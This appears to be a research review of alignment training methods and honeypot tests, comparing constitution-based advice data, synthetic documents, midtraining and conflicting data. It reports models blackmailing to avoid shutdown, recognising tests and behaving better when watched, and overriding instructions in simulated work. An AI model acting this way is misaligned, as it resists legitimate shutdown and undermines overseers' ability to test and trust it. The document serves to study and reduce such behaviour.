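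Anthropic produced this data in six steps, using Claude's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave:

1. Divide the constitution into sections for different prompts to address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing unnatural introductions and excess background.
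5. Generate a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response.

The team used Sonnet 4 because the more capable Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave. The table compares how different training data affected Sonnet 4 on the three honeypot tests.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
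|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for good conduct (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with reasoning about values (30M) | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the test, with reasoning about values (85M) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3M) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with 1/28 of the tokens. It also gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment. Chat data in which only the user faces a dilemma can therefore greatly improve a model's behaviour when the model itself has to act. In one blackmail test after this training, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as a misuse of private information, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the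 company.

It is less clear whether distance from the test made the advice data work better. Without the final rewrite of its responses, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%. The test-like scenarios had reached 3% with a temporary instruction and no such rewrite, although they used about ten times as much data. Most of the advice data's success therefore depended on its responses. A fair test of distance would rewrite the responses to both kinds of scenario in the same way and use equal amounts of data. The advice data may also have done better on the automated assessment because of its rewritten responses.

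Step 4 was partly meant to make the prompts sound more like real users' messages, which tend to be shorter and less organised than the ones Claude had invented. Leaving it out made no measurable difference. This suggests that realistic wording mattered little for the honeypot tests, though it might matter more for ordinary conversations.

### Documents and stories about Claude

If the model had learned bad habits from pretraining text, better text might counteract them. Anthropic generated documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained models on them before ordinary chat fine-tuning. It also had a pretrained model write stories about AI systems that followed the constitution. Neither the documents nor the stories focused on blackmail.

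A large mixture with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the team added data, up to about 350M tokens. Training on text with no direct connection to the test can therefore change how a model behaves in it. The 65% and 19% can't be compared directly with the 22% and 1% above, which average three tests and come from a different starting model.

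Documents taught the constitution's contents better than chat did. Models trained on the same material as questions and answers recalled it less accurately and invented more. The team suggests that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat examples may teach them that an assistant makes things up when asked about itself. The two formats gave more similar results on open-ended questions about values.

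A model can know what a constitution says without following it. Models that recalled the constitution better also resorted to blackmail less, so the documents had some effect on conduct. But the models, even Opus 4.5, still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

In another experiment, the team trained the model on the earlier documents plus about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary but difficult conversations. The stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the comparison. The team does not know whether this psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

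### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Anthropic also tested whether these gains would survive reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitution documents, and then on either generic examples, high-quality safety examples, or answers to questions about the model's values. Anthropic then trained all four by reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start of this stage continued to behave better than the others throughout it.

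This was a fairly easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded good conduct. The result could differ in environments that reward cheating, where Anthropic says its methods would not necessarily prevent a model from learning to cheat.

A separate experiment changed the safety training environments. The original environments were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. The team kept the user's messages and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which the harmful request might seem acceptable. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present.

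Mixing these altered environments with the originals made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. Anthropic calls the effect substantial in the introduction and "small but significant" in the results. The team changed the tools and system prompts together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a model can evidently learn something useful about acting as an agent without performing any agent tasks in safety training.

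### The same examples can teach different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) investigated how documents used in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, affect what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things.

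The two models generalised differently from the chats. The first preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The cheese chats were consistent with both values, so they could not indicate which one the designers intended. Production logs often have the same limitation, because they record what an assistant said but not why it was the right thing to say.

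Li and colleagues then applied the method to the agentic misalignment tests. They wrote a specification explaining, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about the specification, then on single-turn chats that followed it. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
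| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped most when chat data was scarce. When trained on enough chats containing written reasoning, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved, even without the documents. The specification also dealt directly with self-preservation, so the documents were close to the tests in subject, though they looked nothing like the tests.

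Explaining the reasons for rules and adding more detailed rules both improved behaviour, but explanations worked better against one problem, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, while extra rules reduced it to 12%. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that good conduct generalises better when the training data includes the reasons for it.

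### Independent tests of training on documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models. They pointed out that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it learned from the cheese chats. To separate the two effects, they calculated

$$\big[T(+,+) - T(-,+)\big] - \big[T(+,-) - T(-,-)\big]$$

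Here T is how strongly the model expresses the value. The first sign shows whether the model saw the documents, and the second whether it saw the cheese chats. If the documents raise pro-American answers by 20 percentage points with or without the chats, the result is zero, because the documents have added an opinion without changing what the chats teach. A positive result means the documents and chats reinforce each other.

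Baines and colleagues tested two values in each of the six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a strong effect for American values but none for affordability. The original finding therefore holds in some models, but not consistently.

Their repeat of the agentic misalignment experiment was more successful. After training on documents and chats, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time. But when they reversed 2% of the chat responses to oppose the specification, the rate rose to 31%. Reversing 20% raised it to 67%, about the same as the starting model's. The documents still gave some protection, since the model trained without them reached 65% with only 2% of the responses reversed.

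In a fictional shipping game, a small amount of conflicting data almost cancelled the effect of training on documents. The model chose crews for trading voyages and could either follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190M tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

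The documents also did little for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed such rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Most of these results come from one training run in a simple invented game, and Anthropic may have better methods than the public ones. Still, the results are a warning for developers who combine carefully written documents with raw logs. In WildChat, for example, well over 2% of chatbot turns were flagged as toxic.

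OpenAI's less encouraging results, mentioned in the previous section, came from a different kind of document. OpenAI used about 340M tokens describing fictional AI systems that chose either aligned or misaligned actions. On most chat tests, models trained on the aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as a model trained without them. One exception was a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on aligned documents behaved better. On agent tests, neither kind of document made a significant difference on average.

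Several differences could explain why Anthropic's results were stronger. Its documents discussed a detailed constitution, and it followed them with safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Anthropic also relied heavily on a blackmail test, one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good examples helped.

Evidence from OpenAI is more favourable to realistic conversations about good conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed a small amount of synthetic conversation data into ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on health conversations improved results on deception and reward hacking, and training without health or science conversations still improved results on health. OpenAI has therefore also found that training on good conduct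 in one area can improve conduct in others, and it did so without using constitution documents.

### When models recognise the honeypots

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on very similar scenarios, so its score is poor evidence of generalisation. Anthropic also chose not to publish the model's full results on these tests at release. The company explained in the system card, in a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested and that its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real emergency.

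Anthropic's original study supports this concern, because a model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that signs that the model recognised tests grew during training, and warns that its safety tests may therefore understate the risk.

Experiments that suppressed the models' internal signals of test recognition provide further, more direct evidence. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that the suppression made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more but had little effect on Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on honeypot-like scenarios, while Opus 4.5 had trained on chats about ethical problems instead. The commentary tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on recognising a test as a cue to behave well.

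The commentary argues that developers should not train on synthetic honeypots if they also use them as tests. Such training could teach a model that a shutdown notice and a convenient secret usually mean a test. But a developer who leaves every high-stakes decision out of the training data must rely entirely on generalisation for those decisions. Training on more varied scenarios might reduce both problems, provided the model doesn't just learn to recognise a wider range of tests.

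The evidence that honeypot training increases test recognition is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute compared Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's report of the results, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 26.5% of the time without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for Opus 4.5. When asked directly, however, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's own evaluations found that the two models spontaneously mentioned being tested at similar rates. Anthropic had removed parts of its training that encouraged reasoning about being tested, but it is unclear whether it removed anything besides the honeypots, so the difference between the models may have other causes.

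Other kinds of training may have the same effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work with OpenAI, describes alignment training that made o3 at least twice as likely to recognise that it was being tested. But recognition also rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of a larger reinforcement learning run on another model. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that this newer Claude model voiced suspicions of being tested more often than its recent predecessors.

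A model may also treat a test as fiction without saying so. Anthropic found that internal features associated with storytelling became more active on all three honeypots during Opus 4.5's training. One possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that the model increasingly saw the scenarios as low-stakes stories. If so, some of the improvement on these tests might not extend to a real emergency.

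New scenarios can still reveal failures that the old ones don't. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models released after these training changes sometimes overrode instructions in simulated work, though in one scenario they always told their supervisors what they had done.

### Whether safety data should resemble deployment

In the original failure, Claude 4's good conduct in chat did not fully carry over to agent work, which is evidence for making training resemble deployment in at least one respect. Adding tools and longer system prompts to the training chats made them slightly more like agent work and produced a small gain.

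The poor results from training on test-like scenarios are consistent with this, because data can resemble a test without resembling deployment. The honeypots were variations on three unusual stories, whereas real agents handle many kinds of tasks. A model trained on varied agent work is less able to succeed by learning a single pattern. If that work closely matches future use, even fairly narrow learning is valuable, although developers would still need separate tests for rare emergencies.

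The results for responses are a stronger argument against relying on production-like data. Rewriting the advice responses accounted for nearly all the improvement on the honeypots, while more natural prompts made no measurable difference. A developer who trained on logged responses from Claude 4 would have reproduced the judgement that needed correcting. The better responses came instead from revisions Claude made when given the constitution.

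However, none of Anthropic's experiments compared real prompts with invented ones. Claude wrote the dilemmas in the advice data, and the version without step 4 still used Claude's first drafts. Developers could select requests for ethical advice from consenting users' logs, rewrite the responses in the same way, and compare the effects of training on this data with those of training on an equal amount of invented data. Real dilemmas might include pressures and ambiguities that Claude would not invent, but invented dilemmas could cover situations that users have not yet encountered.
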